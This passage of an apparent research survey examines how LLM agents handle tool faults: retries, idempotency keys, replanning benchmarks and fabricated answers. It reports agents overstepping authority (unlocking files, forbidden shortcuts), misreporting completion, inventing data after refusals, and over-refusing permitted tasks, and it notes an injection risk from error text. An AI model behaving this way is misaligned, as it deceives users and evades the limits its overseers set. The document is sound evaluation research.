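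They then built this version into their software, which had to recognise each error from its text. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with transient and permanent tool failures, success on explicit errors rose by 14.2 points for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and by 10.5 points for two models with 32 and 70 billion. For the smaller models, nearly all the gain came from transient faults, where the pass rate rose from 2.7% to 28.3%. A model passes under a permanent fault just by no longer calling tools, so the gain on permanent faults doesn't show that more tasks were finished.

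The software gave the right advice for 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors, no advice for 66.3%, and the wrong advice for the remaining 3.9%, where it mistook permanent errors for transient ones. A comparison program was given the exact fault and put the matching advice in the tool result. It did better than the software by 16.8 points for the smaller models and 18.5 for the larger, even though advice in that position had worked less well in the controlled studies. Accurate information about the fault may therefore matter more than where the advice appears.

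On Kraishan's 24 tasks, the same software made no measurable difference (−1.1 points for the smaller models and +0.5 for the larger). Poor recognition of errors can't be the main reason, because the program with exact information about the fault did no better. Woo and colleagues suggest that correcting one step may not change the final state of a long task.

An agent that doesn't stop after a refusal may invent data, as a small test with Qwen Code shows. Two models each attempted six tasks that needed data from a service that refused access. With the added note, the agent made one request and reported the refusal in all 12 runs. Without it, the agent averaged 7.7 requests with the 8-billion-parameter model and 3.8 with the 32-billion-parameter one. In five of those 12 runs it wrote a result file, which could only contain invented data.

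The note also creates a security risk. It copies text from a tool into a user message, which models tend to treat as more authoritative than tool output, so an attacker who controls the error text could use it to give the agent instructions. Woo and colleagues did not test this.

### When the record of a failure leads to a repeat

Harnesses keep failed calls in the conversation so that the model can learn from them, but this can make very small models more likely to repeat the failed call. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters on a set of simulated office tools. For each failed call, it measured how likely the model was to choose that call from four candidates. The average probability rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 once the call and its error were in the conversation.

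Most of this increase came from the text of the call. When Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral acknowledgement, 83% of the effect remained. Changing the length of the error message made almost no difference, and neither did telling the models not to repeat failed calls. These models seem to copy what they have just written, regardless of the response that follows.

The finding is narrower than the jump from 0.06 to 0.54 suggests, because Gumaan wrote the failed calls himself. The models were seldom going to make those calls anyway, so the probability had little room to fall. In a second test, Qwen2.5-0.5B worked on 24 tasks and made its own mistakes. When its failed calls stayed in the record as usual, 31% of them exactly repeated an earlier failure. When the harness deleted each failed call, 80% did. A model that always picks the most likely next word will repeat its mistake if the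 harness restores the same conversation. Six identical failures in six steps would give a repeat rate of 83%.

Woo and colleagues found that, in models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, a recorded failure made the same call less likely on average, but more likely in about 12% of cases. In the first test, the record had encouraged copying. This difference suggests that recorded failures are mainly a problem for the smallest models, but the two studies used different tasks.

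Reducing repeated calls didn't help Gumaan's agent complete more tasks. Replacing the failed call in the usual record with a short description cut exact repeats from 31% to 16%, but task success fell from 42% to 33%. Blocking the model from writing the same call again cut exact repeats to 8% and left success at 42%. The instruction not to repeat calls raised success to 58% without clearly reducing repetition. These figures are rough because they come from only 24 tasks, but they show why a repeat rate can't be used to measure recovery.

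### A payment with a lost confirmation

The tools in Woo and colleagues' controlled studies only read data, so a needless retry just wasted time. Needlessly retrying a tool that writes data can do serious harm.

Suppose an agent pays a supplier's invoice for 240 euros. The bank makes the payment, but the confirmation gets lost and the agent receives a timeout. If the agent treats the timeout as a transient error and repeats the call, the supplier receives 480 euros. Woo and colleagues' advice for transient errors would encourage this mistake. They warn that the advice suits only calls that are safe to repeat, but their software cannot check whether a call is safe.

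Setting a passenger's seat to 14C is idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect, but adding 60 euros to a bill is not. A service can make non-idempotent operations safe to repeat with an *idempotency key*, an identifier that the client creates for one intended action and sends with every attempt. The service stores the key with the result, and if the same key arrives again, it returns the stored result without repeating the action.

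The table shows how much the supplier receives in four situations, depending on how the agent behaves.

| What happened to the first request | Repeats at once after a timeout | Looks for the payment, then repeats if it finds none | Uses the same key every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never reached the bank | 240 | 240 | 240 |
| The bank paid, but the confirmation got lost | 480 | 240 | 240 |
| The bank pays 90 seconds after the request | 480 | 480 if the agent looks too early | 240 |
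| The network delivered it twice, and the bank confirmed | 480 | 480 | 240 |

In the last case the agent sees a success message and has no reason to retry, so only a key on the first request can prevent the second payment.

Checking cannot fully solve the problem of a delayed payment. Suppose the bank accepts no keys, and the agent waits five minutes after a timeout before paying again. If the original request was lost, the agent has to pay again to finish the task. But if the request is only slow and will go through after six minutes, the agent sees the same timeout and the same missing payment, so it pays again and the supplier receives the money twice. A longer wait can fail in the same way unless the bank guarantees that no payment will be delayed beyond it.

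### Duplicated writes by current models

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested agents in all these situations, using simulated services for billing, email, support tickets and similar work. The study covers nine models and 25,930 runs. A ledger outside the agent's reach recorded every effect, and a run counted as a duplicate even if the agent later undid the extra action. The table compares six frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with two weaker ones, GPT-5.4 mini and MAI-Code-1.1-Flash.

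| Fault | Duplicates, six frontier models | Duplicates, two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| Write succeeded, agent received a timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| Write succeeded, agent received a server error | 8% | 47% |
| Timeout, write took effect 90 seconds later | 56% | 70% and 71% |
| Network delivered the write twice | 74% | 75% and 75% |

After an ordinary lost confirmation, the frontier models nearly always checked before retrying. They still retried when needed, since agents completed 99% of tasks in which the original write had never happened. They did far better than the open models in Woo and colleagues' study, although the tasks and instructions also differed.

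When writes were delayed, agents often checked too early. In 297 runs they repeated the write within a minute, and 69% of these runs ended in a duplicate. In another 123 runs they waited at least a minute, and all of these ended in a duplicate. Nearly all of these 123 runs used a service whose search results lagged behind its data. The agents waited as long as the documentation said the search results might lag, but that lag was unrelated to when the original request would finish.

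The double-delivery figures hardly differ between models because they mostly reflect how many of the writes accepted no key, which depends on the tools. An evaluator would learn almost nothing about the agents by comparing them on this fault alone.

Li then changed only the tools, so that every write accepted a key. In a test with four models, agents used the keys in 98% of runs with a fault, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 delayed writes that an agent repeated with the original key produced a duplicate. Because the service treats a new key as a new payment, the remaining duplicates occurred when agents left the key off the first attempt or made up a new one for the retry, for instance by adding "retry1" to the old one.

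Being able to check earlier writes sometimes made agents too confident. When a service let them look up those writes, the frontier models duplicated 28% to 31% of non-idempotent writes. When it didn't, they usually asked a human operator and duplicated 13%. Li's simulated operator nearly always answered and knew the truth, so the advantage of asking would probably be smaller in practice.

Two features of the test set-up also affected the results. Automatic retries in the software between model and tool cut the share of runs with exactly one correct effect from 72% to 50%, because the software repeated writes before the model saw any error. Each of Li's tasks also ended with a sentence asking for every action to happen exactly once. Without that sentence, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for faults that a look-up could resolve, mostly among the weaker models, and from 58% to 71% for delayed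 writes. Agents may therefore do worse than the main results suggest when users don't include such a request.

### Recovering after a crash

An idempotency key stops the bank from paying twice, but it doesn't show whether the bank has paid. Xu's experiments on the software around the model separate these two problems. They cover ten kinds of fault and compare four versions of the software, plus three made by removing parts of the full version, in 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux.

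Besides keeping a ledger and giving each action a fixed key, the full version checks the database after a crash.

When Xu removed the ledger but kept the keys, the software still caused no duplicates in 300 trials. But the database had changed without the software having a record that the action was complete in all 170 trials that tested for this. The software recovered in 200 of 300 trials, while the full version recovered in all 300. When he kept the ledger but removed the check that runs after a crash, the software again caused no duplicates, but after all 100 crashes that followed a write, it could not determine whether the write had happened.

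This last result partly follows from the design. Xu's software reports an unfinished action as unknown and doesn't send it again. Li proves that a client can make a request take effect exactly once by resending it with the same key until it gets an answer. The two findings are compatible because a client that has crashed can resend the request this way only if it saved the key and a note that the request was still open.

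Besides the keys, a database check prevented some duplicates. In the supplementary trials with lost or delayed responses, the simpler versions repeated every alert and ticket update, but never a change to a case's status. The database accepted that change only if the case was still in its earlier state, so it rejected the second attempt. The repeated ticket updates left the ticket with the same contents as a single update would have. Xu reasonably counts these updates as duplicates because the database performed two operations, but the count doesn't measure harm.

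On Linux, the version with full protection handled about 42 operations per second, while the simplest version handled 319. The full version also marked an action complete only if its evidence had been saved, so when Xu made evidence writes fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved.

The trials reuse 24 constructed cases, so their number makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The matching results on Windows and Linux show that one program behaves consistently, which is weaker evidence than an independent replication. Xu has not released the data or the code.

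### Scoring repetition

An evaluator has to count repeated calls separately from repeated effects. The table again uses the example of the 240-euro invoice whose confirmation was lost. An identical repeat uses the same tool and arguments as the failed call, while a changed retry alters at least one argument.

| What happened after the timeout | Identical repeats | Changed retries | Payments made |
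|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sent the same call, without a key | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| The agent sent the same call, with its original key | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The agent sent the call with a new key | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| The agent looked up the payment and stopped | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The agent sent the same call, then refunded the extra payment | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| The harness retried automatically, without a key | 0 | 0 | 2 |

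A score based only on identical repeats would be the same for the agents in the first two rows, although only one paid twice. It would also miss the payments caused by the new key and by the harness. A final balance of 240 euros would not show the refunded payment, which may still have cost a fee or left an account overdrawn for a day.

A program that counts identical repeats should ignore trivial differences between calls. Gumaan parses each call and sorts its named arguments, so a call with reordered arguments still counts as a repeat. Changed retries are worth reporting separately, because some may be sensible attempts to correct the call.

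For reads, the number of repeated calls mostly measures wasted time. For writes, the evaluator should wait for delayed requests to finish, then count the effects in a record that neither the agent nor the harness controls. Li also records what the agent did between the error and the retry, such as checking the state first, reusing the key or asking a person. These details distinguish an agent that retried safely from one that repeated the call blindly and was lucky that the original had failed.

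The agent's own report is a poor source for any of these counts. In 90% of Li's runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, and in 80% it also listed no action as uncertain.

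## Finding another route to the goal

Some faults persist no matter how often the agent repeats or corrects its call. If the airline has shut down its flight search, the agent has to find Thursday's flights another way, perhaps through a partner's search tool, or tell the customer that it can't. Researchers call this change of plan *replanning*.

The overall success rate is a poor measure of replanning. If the agent still moves the booking with the airline's search disabled, it may have switched to the partner's search after the error, or it may never have encountered the fault, like the agents in Iannillo's tests that did the sum themselves. If it fails, it may have looked for another route and found none, or given up before it reached the search. To tell these cases apart, the evaluator needs a record of whether the agent encountered the fault and a list of the routes that would have worked.

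### Tasks with known routes

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolMaze, a benchmark built to supply both. It has 270 simulated tools for travel, finance, shopping, office work, smart-home devices and general use. Of these, 78 retrieve information, 69 transform it (by converting a temperature, for example) and 123 take an action such as sending an email. ToolMaze also has 126 groups of equivalents. In some groups one tool can replace another, and in others one chain of tools can replace another chain.

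To create a task, a language model arranges tools into a graph, in which an arrow from one call to another means the second uses the first one's output. A program then lists every valid route through the graph before a language model turns the graph into a user's request. A second model tries to reconstruct the graph from the request alone, and Zhu and colleagues keep the task only if the two graphs match.

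The tasks come in four levels, with 100 tasks in each.

| Level | Structure | Valid routes per task, on average | Average length in calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A single chain with no alternatives | 1 | 5.3 |
| 2 | One step that can be done in another way | 2 | 5.8 |
| 3 | A chain of tools that a different chain can replace | 2 | 6.7 |
| 4 | Several replaceable parts | 6 | 11.0 |

Each task runs once without a fault and once under each of four faults, for 2,000 test cases in total. The explicit faults return errors such as "Service Temporarily Unavailable" or "Tool Not Found", and the silent ones return a corrupted result, such as a negative price or the weather in the wrong city. A language model wrote the corrupted results under instructions to make them obvious to anyone with common sense, so agents should usually have been able to notice them. The transient faults clear after one call.

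ToolMaze attaches the fault to whichever tool in a group of equivalent tools the agent calls first, and leaves the others working. Every agent that reaches the group encounters a fault and still has a way around it. If Zhu and colleagues had instead broken one named tool in each task, agents that preferred its equivalent would have avoided the fault. At level 4, ToolMaze does this separately for each replaceable part, so one run can contain several faults. However, an agent gets no credit for choosing the more reliable tool, because whichever one it chooses first breaks.

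### Three measures, worked by hand

The first two measures are simple shares:

task success = successful runs / all runs

recovery rate = runs that met the fault and recovered / runs that met the fault

An agent recovers if it repeats the call after a transient fault, takes an alternative route, or stops when no route is left. It can recover and still fail the task later. At level 1 there is no alternative route, so the only correct response to a permanent fault is to stop, which ToolMaze also counts as task success.

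The third measure is the cost of recovery. Let *c* be the number of tool calls the agent makes after the first faulty response, and *c\** the smallest number that would have finished the task. For a run that met the fault,

cost = 1 − c\*/c if the agent completes the task, and 1 if it fails

recovery cost = sum of these costs / all runs

Suppose the flight-booking task has this graph, with two searches that do the same job:

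look up booking → airline search *or* partner search → change booking → send confirmation

The agent calls the airline search, so the permanent fault attaches to that tool. The shortest way to finish is now to call the partner search, change the booking and send the confirmation, so *c\** is 3. The table shows five possible runs.

| What the agent did | Met the fault | Recovered | Completed the task | Cost |
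|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the partner search at once and finished in 3 calls | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Repeated the broken search three times, then switched and finished, 6 calls in all | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.5 |
| Switched at once, then booked the wrong flight | Yes | Yes | No | 1 |
| Repeated the broken search until it ran out of steps | Yes | No | No | 1 |
| Gave up after looking up the booking | No | – | No | 0 |

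Task success is 2 out of 5 (40%), the recovery rate is 3 out of 4 (75%), and the recovery cost is 2.5/5 = 0.5. The last run never met the fault, so it doesn't affect the recovery rate. It lowers task success but improves the recovery cost, because it adds nothing to the sum and still counts as one of the five runs. Dividing by the four runs that met the fault would give a recovery cost of 0.63.

This quirk affects the published results. On level-2 tasks with an explicit permanent fault, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and GLM-5.1 have almost the same recovery cost, 0.278 and 0.279. But their recovery rates are consistent with 29 recoveries in the 62 runs that reached the fault for Qwen and 65 in 94 for GLM, so Qwen didn't reach the fault in about 38 of its 100 runs. Averaged over only the runs that reached the fault, the costs are about 0.45 for Qwen and 0.30 for GLM. Recovery rate is therefore more useful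 than recovery cost for comparing agents.

### Retrying is easier than rerouting

The table gives task success for four of the strongest models that Zhu and colleagues tested, all older than the current best models. They did not mention in the prompt that tools might fail.

| Model | No fault | Explicit transient | Explicit permanent | Silent transient | Silent permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
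| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 49.0% | 27.0% | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.8% | 60.0% | 32.5% | 8.0% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 59.8% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.8% | 68.0% | 34.8% | 12.0% | 9.8% |

GPT-5.5 fell from 70% to 67% under explicit transient faults and averaged 31% across all four faults, about the same as DeepSeek. The rates are consistent with one run per task and condition, so each figure in the table has a margin of up to 5 points either way.

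An explicit transient fault requires only a second call, and DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 lost almost nothing to it. Claude, which had the highest success rate without faults, lost 28 points. When it met such a fault it recovered about 60% of the time, compared with 85% for DeepSeek. Explicit permanent faults hurt every model badly. (Kraishan, too, found that recovery suffered most after a missing tool.)

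The averages for permanent faults combine two skills, because level 1 rewards stopping and the other levels reward rerouting. The next table separates the two skills and shows task success without a fault and with an explicit permanent fault.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87% → 6% | 81% → 55% | 79% → 23% | 61% → 24% |
| GLM-5.1 | 87% → 3% | 77% → 67% | 79% → 28% | 60% → 32% |
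| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 82% → 5% | 74% → 68% | 74% → 38% | 49% → 28% |

At level 1 these models almost never stopped correctly, but their low scores may partly measure obedience to the prompt. The prompt told them to complete every part of the request, while ToolMaze fails an agent that continues to later steps after the broken one. An agent could therefore fail even if it did the remaining work and truthfully reported the missing step.

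Levels 2 and 3 give the clearest evidence that these models could replace a tool far more reliably than a plan. Both levels have two valid routes per task on average, and without faults the models did about equally well on both. With a permanent fault, success was 30 to 39 points lower at level 3 than at level 2. At level 2, an agent can often recover by calling the obvious substitute without changing the rest of its plan. At level 3, it has to abandon a chain, perhaps halfway through, and start a different one.

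Too few runs with silent faults succeeded to allow much comparison. On level-1 tasks with a silent transient fault, where repeating one call would have been enough, Claude succeeded in none of 100 runs, DeepSeek in one and GLM in two. Some agents may have noticed the bad value and mentioned it without calling the tool again, which ToolMaze doesn't count as recovery.

A later experiment suggests that noticing a fault and finding an alternative are separate difficulties. *Outcome Monitors* reports runs with four DeepSeek and Qwen models on 80 of ToolMaze's level-3 and level-4 tasks with silent faults. The agents completed 35 of 320 runs (10.9%), although they were already prompted to inspect unexpected results. When a program flagged suspicious results and listed alternative tools that the agents already had, they completed 90 (28.1%). In a separate test with two of the models, the warning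 without the list brought no gain, and restoring the list added 11.4 points.

### The claim about model size

Zhu and colleagues conclude that fault tolerance improves 3.66 times more slowly with model size than ordinary task success does. They plotted both against the number of parameters, on a logarithmic scale, for the study's six open-weight models and fitted a straight line to each. For every tenfold increase in parameters, success without faults rose by 17.85 percentage points and the recovery rate rose by 4.88, which gives the ratio of 3.66.

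Six models are too few to support such a precise ratio, and they come from four developers who trained them differently. The best comparison within one family is between Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which has 11 times as many parameters. With the standard prompt, both skills barely changed with size. The success rates without faults were 41.5% for the smaller model and 42.0% for the larger, and the average recovery rates were 29.5% and 29.6%. The slope for task success comes largely from GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which are large but differ from the Qwen models in many other ways.

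The ratio also depends on the units. With the standard prompt, the six models averaged 55% on task success and 30% on recovery. Relative to those averages, a tenfold increase in model size is associated with a rise of about a third in task success and a sixth in recovery, so the ratio is closer to two. Silent faults make up half of the recovery measure, and nearly every model scored close to zero on them. The results show that a model can be good at ordinary tasks and poor at recovery, as Claude was, but they don't establish how either skill changes with size.

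### Repairing the obstacle

ToolMaze's tools are mostly lookup tables that return a prepared output for each valid input. This makes runs repeatable and lets Zhu and colleagues list all the routes, but it also limits the agent to those routes. On a real computer, an agent might find a forgotten backup, write a short program to replace the broken tool, or repair the fault.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested the last of these possibilities in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. Their test environment, RetryRealistic, uses real files, and the operating system enforces the permissions. In one fault, nobody has permission to read the file the agent needs.

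In the main experiment, a block prevented agents from changing the permission. Every task was designed with an alternative route, but the four agents tested got the right answer in only 6.6% of these runs, and 78.1% ended in honest failure. When a file seemed to be missing, they were correct in 58.6% of runs. The difference may come from where the faults were injected. Kaynar and colleagues faked the missing file by intercepting a particular tool call, while the denied permission applied to every tool.

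Kaynar and colleagues then removed the block and repeated the 24 tasks. DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, which is consistent with an increase from 7 to 59 of 72 runs. The agent probably changed the permission in most of those 59 runs, since it had rarely succeeded without doing so. None of the other three agents gained much; Llama-3.1-8B, for example, rose only from 0% to 4.2%. The block therefore caused most of DeepSeek-V4's earlier failures, and an evaluator using simulated files would never have discovered that the agent could make the repair.

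### When a workaround is a violation

Whether DeepSeek-V4 did well in those runs depends on why the file was locked. Restoring the permission was a sensible repair if a faulty script had removed it by accident, but a break-in if the owner had locked the file to keep people out. The error message is the same in both cases, and the fact that the sandbox allows the change doesn't show which one applies. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that being able to delete a user's files doesn't give an agent permission to do so.

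The choice of reading can reverse a study's results.

| What the agent does | If the lock is an accident it may repair | If the lock is a limit on its authority |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the permission and reads the file | Recovery | Violation, even if the answer is right |
| Reads a copy in another folder | Recovery | Violation if the limit covers the information as well as the file |
| Asks whether it may change the permission | Acceptable, but slower | Correct |
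| Reports that it can't read the file | Honest failure | Correct |

Under the second reading, the 78.1% of runs that ended in honest failure were the good ones, and DeepSeek-V4's improvement was a large rise in violations. Researchers already disagree on this. Woo and colleagues accept only stopping after "permission denied", while Kaynar and colleagues count a successful repair as recovery. In ToolMaze, the 12 messages for explicit permanent faults include "Access Forbidden", "Account Suspended" and "Unavailable For Legal Reasons", and at levels 2 to 4 an agent passes by switching to another tool. Passing the agent is reasonable if the error concerns one supplier's service and the user has offered the agent another, but it would reward a bad habit if the restriction was meant to stop the activity altogether.

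Agents sometimes exceed their authority while completing tasks. Zhang and colleagues scored completion and authorisation separately in 286 tasks, such as one that asked the agent to suggest which emails to delete without deleting any. Four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, completed 6,327 of 6,864 runs, and in 1,209 of the completed runs (19.1%) the agent also did something the user had not authorised. Agents that consulted the user before finishing took unauthorised actions less often (14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6%), but this may be because more careful agents were more likely to ask. The tasks cover many kinds of pressure besides broken tools, so these rates don't show how often a fault leads to a violation.

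The effect on a score can be larger when a shortcut is tempting. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 648 tasks, each with a permitted route and an easier forbidden one, such as searching a manager's mailbox to improve a draft email. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the task in 92.3% of runs, but did so within bounds in only 39.9%. Cao and colleagues kept only tasks in which trial agents had sometimes taken the shortcut, which makes this a stress test. The limits also rest partly on unstated professional norms, and people who checked 20 of the tasks judged the permitted route workable in only 70% of them. Some apparent violations may therefore reflect unclear rules or the lack of a workable permitted route.

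Penalising every workaround would favour agents that refuse to act, since refusing avoids all violations. In *AgentBoundary*, Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) created variants of the same workflow that differed in whether the agent had permission and whether the task looked risky. GPT-5.5 avoided unsafe actions in 99.5% of the forbidden tasks that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of the permitted tasks that looked risky. Kimi K3 was equally safe and completed 58.7%, so that level of safety did not require completing as few permitted tasks as GPT-5.5 did. Some tasks went uncompleted because of ordinary mistakes rather than refusals.

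### Stating the authority in the task

A written statement of authority can change what an agent does. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), agents had a working login to a server and had to check its free disk space. All of them stopped when the server displayed a notice telling agents to stay out, and all completed the task when there was no notice. When the instructions added that the owner had authorised the check, the most capable model went ahead despite the notice. Agents running in Claude Code still stopped, because they gave the notice more weight than the claim in their instructions. The task should therefore also state which source takes precedence when two disagree.

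In a fault-injection test, an evaluator can give the agent the same locked file under two sets of instructions. For example, the agent might have to report last month's sales when the file with the figures returns "permission denied".

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Files in this folder are sometimes locked by mistake. You may change their permissions." | "Don't change permissions or look for copies of locked files. If you can't read a file, tell me." |
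| Correct response | Unlock this file, report the right total and mention the change | Leave the file locked and report that the total is unavailable |
| Violation | Changing permissions outside the folder | Changing any permission, or taking the figures from a copy |
| Honest failure | Reporting that the file is locked, without a total | Not scored separately, because this is the correct response |

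An agent that always unlocks the file will pass version A and fail version B, and one that always stops will fail A and pass B. The evaluator should publish the two scores separately, since an average would give both agents 50%. The check for violations has to use the trajectory as well as the final file permissions, because an agent could unlock the file, read it and lock it again before finishing.

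## What the agent reports when the data are missing or wrong

Suppose a manager asks an agent for last month's revenue, and the tool that reads the sales file returns only half of it. If the agent replies that it couldn't read the whole file, the manager loses some time but knows to look for the figure elsewhere. If it replies with a wrong total, the manager may put that total in a budget. Both runs lower the agent's success rate by the same amount.

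The first reply is an *honest failure*, in which the agent doesn't complete the task and doesn't claim that it did. The second is a *fabrication*, in which the agent states as fact a result that is wrong or that its tools did not support. An agent that correctly adds up incomplete numbers and reports the total as fact has also fabricated a result, even if it made nothing up.

Suppose two agents each find the right total in 60 of 100 runs. In the remaining 40, the first agent reports that it failed, and the second gives a wrong total. Every total the first agent gives is right, but 40% of the second agent's totals are wrong, and the manager can't tell which ones to check.

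### Real files and known answers

Kaynar and colleagues built RetryRealistic, the test environment with the locked files, mainly to measure this difference. It gives an agent eight tools. Four read, write, list and look for files, and the other four run shell commands, query a database, send requests to a web server and do arithmetic. The files, the SQLite databases and the shell are real, although the shell accepts only 24 commands. The web server runs on the same machine and returns prepared data, so every agent gets the same responses.

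Each of the 30 tasks requires a minimum number of tool calls, ranging from two to seven. Every task has a correct answer that a program can check and an alternative route to that answer. A fault fires on the first call that uses a specified tool with a particular argument, such as a certain file name. Three of the nine faults (timeouts, network errors and locked databases) clear on half of all retries, and the other six never clear.

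Four agents attempted every task three times under each fault that applied to it, for a total of 2,100 runs. Another 360 runs had no fault. Each run had a limit of 20 steps. All four models are weaker than the best current ones. The last column of the table, calculated from the other columns, shows how often the agent was right when it gave an answer.

| Model | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure | Stated answers that were right |
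|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% | 64% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% | 92% |
| All four | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% | 72% |

Claude Haiku and DeepSeek found the correct answer about equally often. But when they gave an answer, Claude Haiku was wrong nearly one time in four and DeepSeek about one time in 13. Someone who can't check the answers would be much better off with DeepSeek, but comparing success rates would hardly show this.

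Some of these wrong answers probably had nothing to do with the faults. The figures include 118 runs, out of 2,100, in which the fault never fired, and a small model like Llama-3.1-8B may get a sum wrong even with correct data. The published tables cover only the fault-injection runs, so readers can't subtract the rate at which the same agents gave wrong answers when every tool worked.

### Grading the final answer

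Kaynar and colleagues first considered sorting the runs by behaviour, into categories such as retry loops, drifting from the task and fabrication. Two language-model judges sorted a sample of 216 runs and chose the same category for only 67% of them (κ = 0.58). Such categories are difficult to use partly because they overlap. An agent may repeat a failing call five times and then invent an answer, and a judge has to decide which matters more.

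The judges agreed much more often when they compared the final answer with the known correct one and labeled it correct, fabricated or an honest failure: they gave the same label on 94% of the same runs (κ = 0.91). The published results come from a third judge, Claude Opus 5.5, and one of the first two judges agreed with it on 94% of the sample.

This is good evidence that the three outcomes are easier to grade consistently than the behaviours. It is weaker evidence that the grades are right, because all three judges are Claude models and may make the same mistakes. A sample graded by people would help to settle this.

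The honest-failure category is also broader than its name suggests, because it includes runs in which the agent states no result or gives no answer at all. An agent that runs out of steps counts as honest even if it has told the user nothing. So would an agent that saves a wrong total in a file and reports only that the file is ready, since that answer states no result.

### Half a revenue table

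In one task, the agent had to add up a company's revenue, but the read returned only half of the rows. The agent reported a "total revenue across all rows" of $32,000; the correct total was $48,750. It had added the rows it received correctly, but it wrongly claimed that these were all the rows, without checking.

Truncated results like this one led to fabrication far more often than any other fault.

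| Fault | On a retry | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial result | Partial again | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | Same damage | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | Fails again | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | Works half the time | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | Works half the time | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Login required | Fails again | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
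| Command ends with an error code | Fails again | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| File not found | Fails again | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Locked database | Works half the time | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

Agents fabricated in 38.3% of runs with a partial result and 15.3% of runs with denied access. Kaynar and colleagues' explanation is that an agent can calculate a plausible total from half a table but not from a "permission denied" message.

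The 38.3% fabrication rate probably understates the effect of a partial result. In 84 of the runs, the fault fired but changed nothing, for example because the query had returned only one row and there was nothing to cut. In about 17 others, it never fired. That leaves 223 of 324 runs in which the agent received damaged data. If all the fabrications came from those runs, the rate among them was 56%.

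However, agents may not have been able to avoid all of these errors. In web responses, the fault rescales numbers instead of removing rows, and a rescaled price may look normal. The paper doesn't report how many damaged results came with evidence against them, which He and colleagues required for their benchmark. The rate therefore includes both careless answers and some that a careful person might also have given.

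Kaynar and colleagues also conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model, because fault type explains 6.1% of the variance in fabrication and the model explains 3.8%. Most of that difference seems to come from one fault, partial results. Across the other eight faults, the fabrication rate ranges from 6.1% to 16.4%, which is narrower than the range of 5.5% to 25.9% across the four models. The shares of variance also depend on which faults and models the researchers chose, so they don't show whether fault type or model matters more in general.

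An agent that is denied access to data may also fail to report it honestly. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) includes a task in which the agent can't open the file it needs, and measures how often it gives a plausible answer anyway instead of reporting the failure. GPT-4.1 gave such answers least often, at 27.5%, and Kimi-K2 most often, at 97.5%. The agents guessed, or simulated what the file might have contained. Both rates are well above the 15.3% for denied access in RetryRealistic, but the tasks, models and scoring all differ, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of them.

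GPT-5's behavior in the same study is harder to classify. It often wrote its own source file but consistently added a statement that the file was synthetic, which the study counts as honest. A user who reads the statement can ignore the invented data, but a program that later opens the file may not have that information. An evaluator should therefore check whether the warning is in the file as well as in the message.

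### The same call with different content

Partial results and denied permissions differ in more than their content, since no tool can open a locked file. Kaynar and colleagues therefore ran another experiment that varied only the returned content and kept the fault's starting point, tool and duration the same. They ran each of 27 tasks three times with each of four models, for a total of 324 runs per kind of content.

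| What the tool returned | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A message that the data were unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

Agents fabricated more than twice as often after a partial result as after a denial. The rest of the set-up was the same, so this is much stronger evidence that the content itself causes fabrication than the comparison of faults is.

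As the honest-failure column shows, the agents admitted failure about as often when the tool reported that the data were unavailable as when it returned partial data. They found the correct answer more often when the data were reported unavailable, presumably because the message gave them a reason to look elsewhere. A partial result gave them a number to report and less reason to keep looking.

Kaynar and colleagues write that hard denials drive honest failure, but the honest-failure rate for denied permissions was 78.1% in the main experiment and only 23.5% in this one. With the locked file in the main experiment, most agents probably reported failure because they had no other way to get the data. Whether a denial leads to a correct answer or an honest failure seems to depend on whether the agent can get the data another way.

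The effect of partial data also varied by model. DeepSeek fabricated in 25% of its runs with partial data and in none of its runs with a denial. Llama-3.1-8B fabricated in 37% and 33%, a difference of about three runs out of 81. It often gave a wrong answer even when the tool returned a message that the data were unavailable.

### Accepting bad data at first contact

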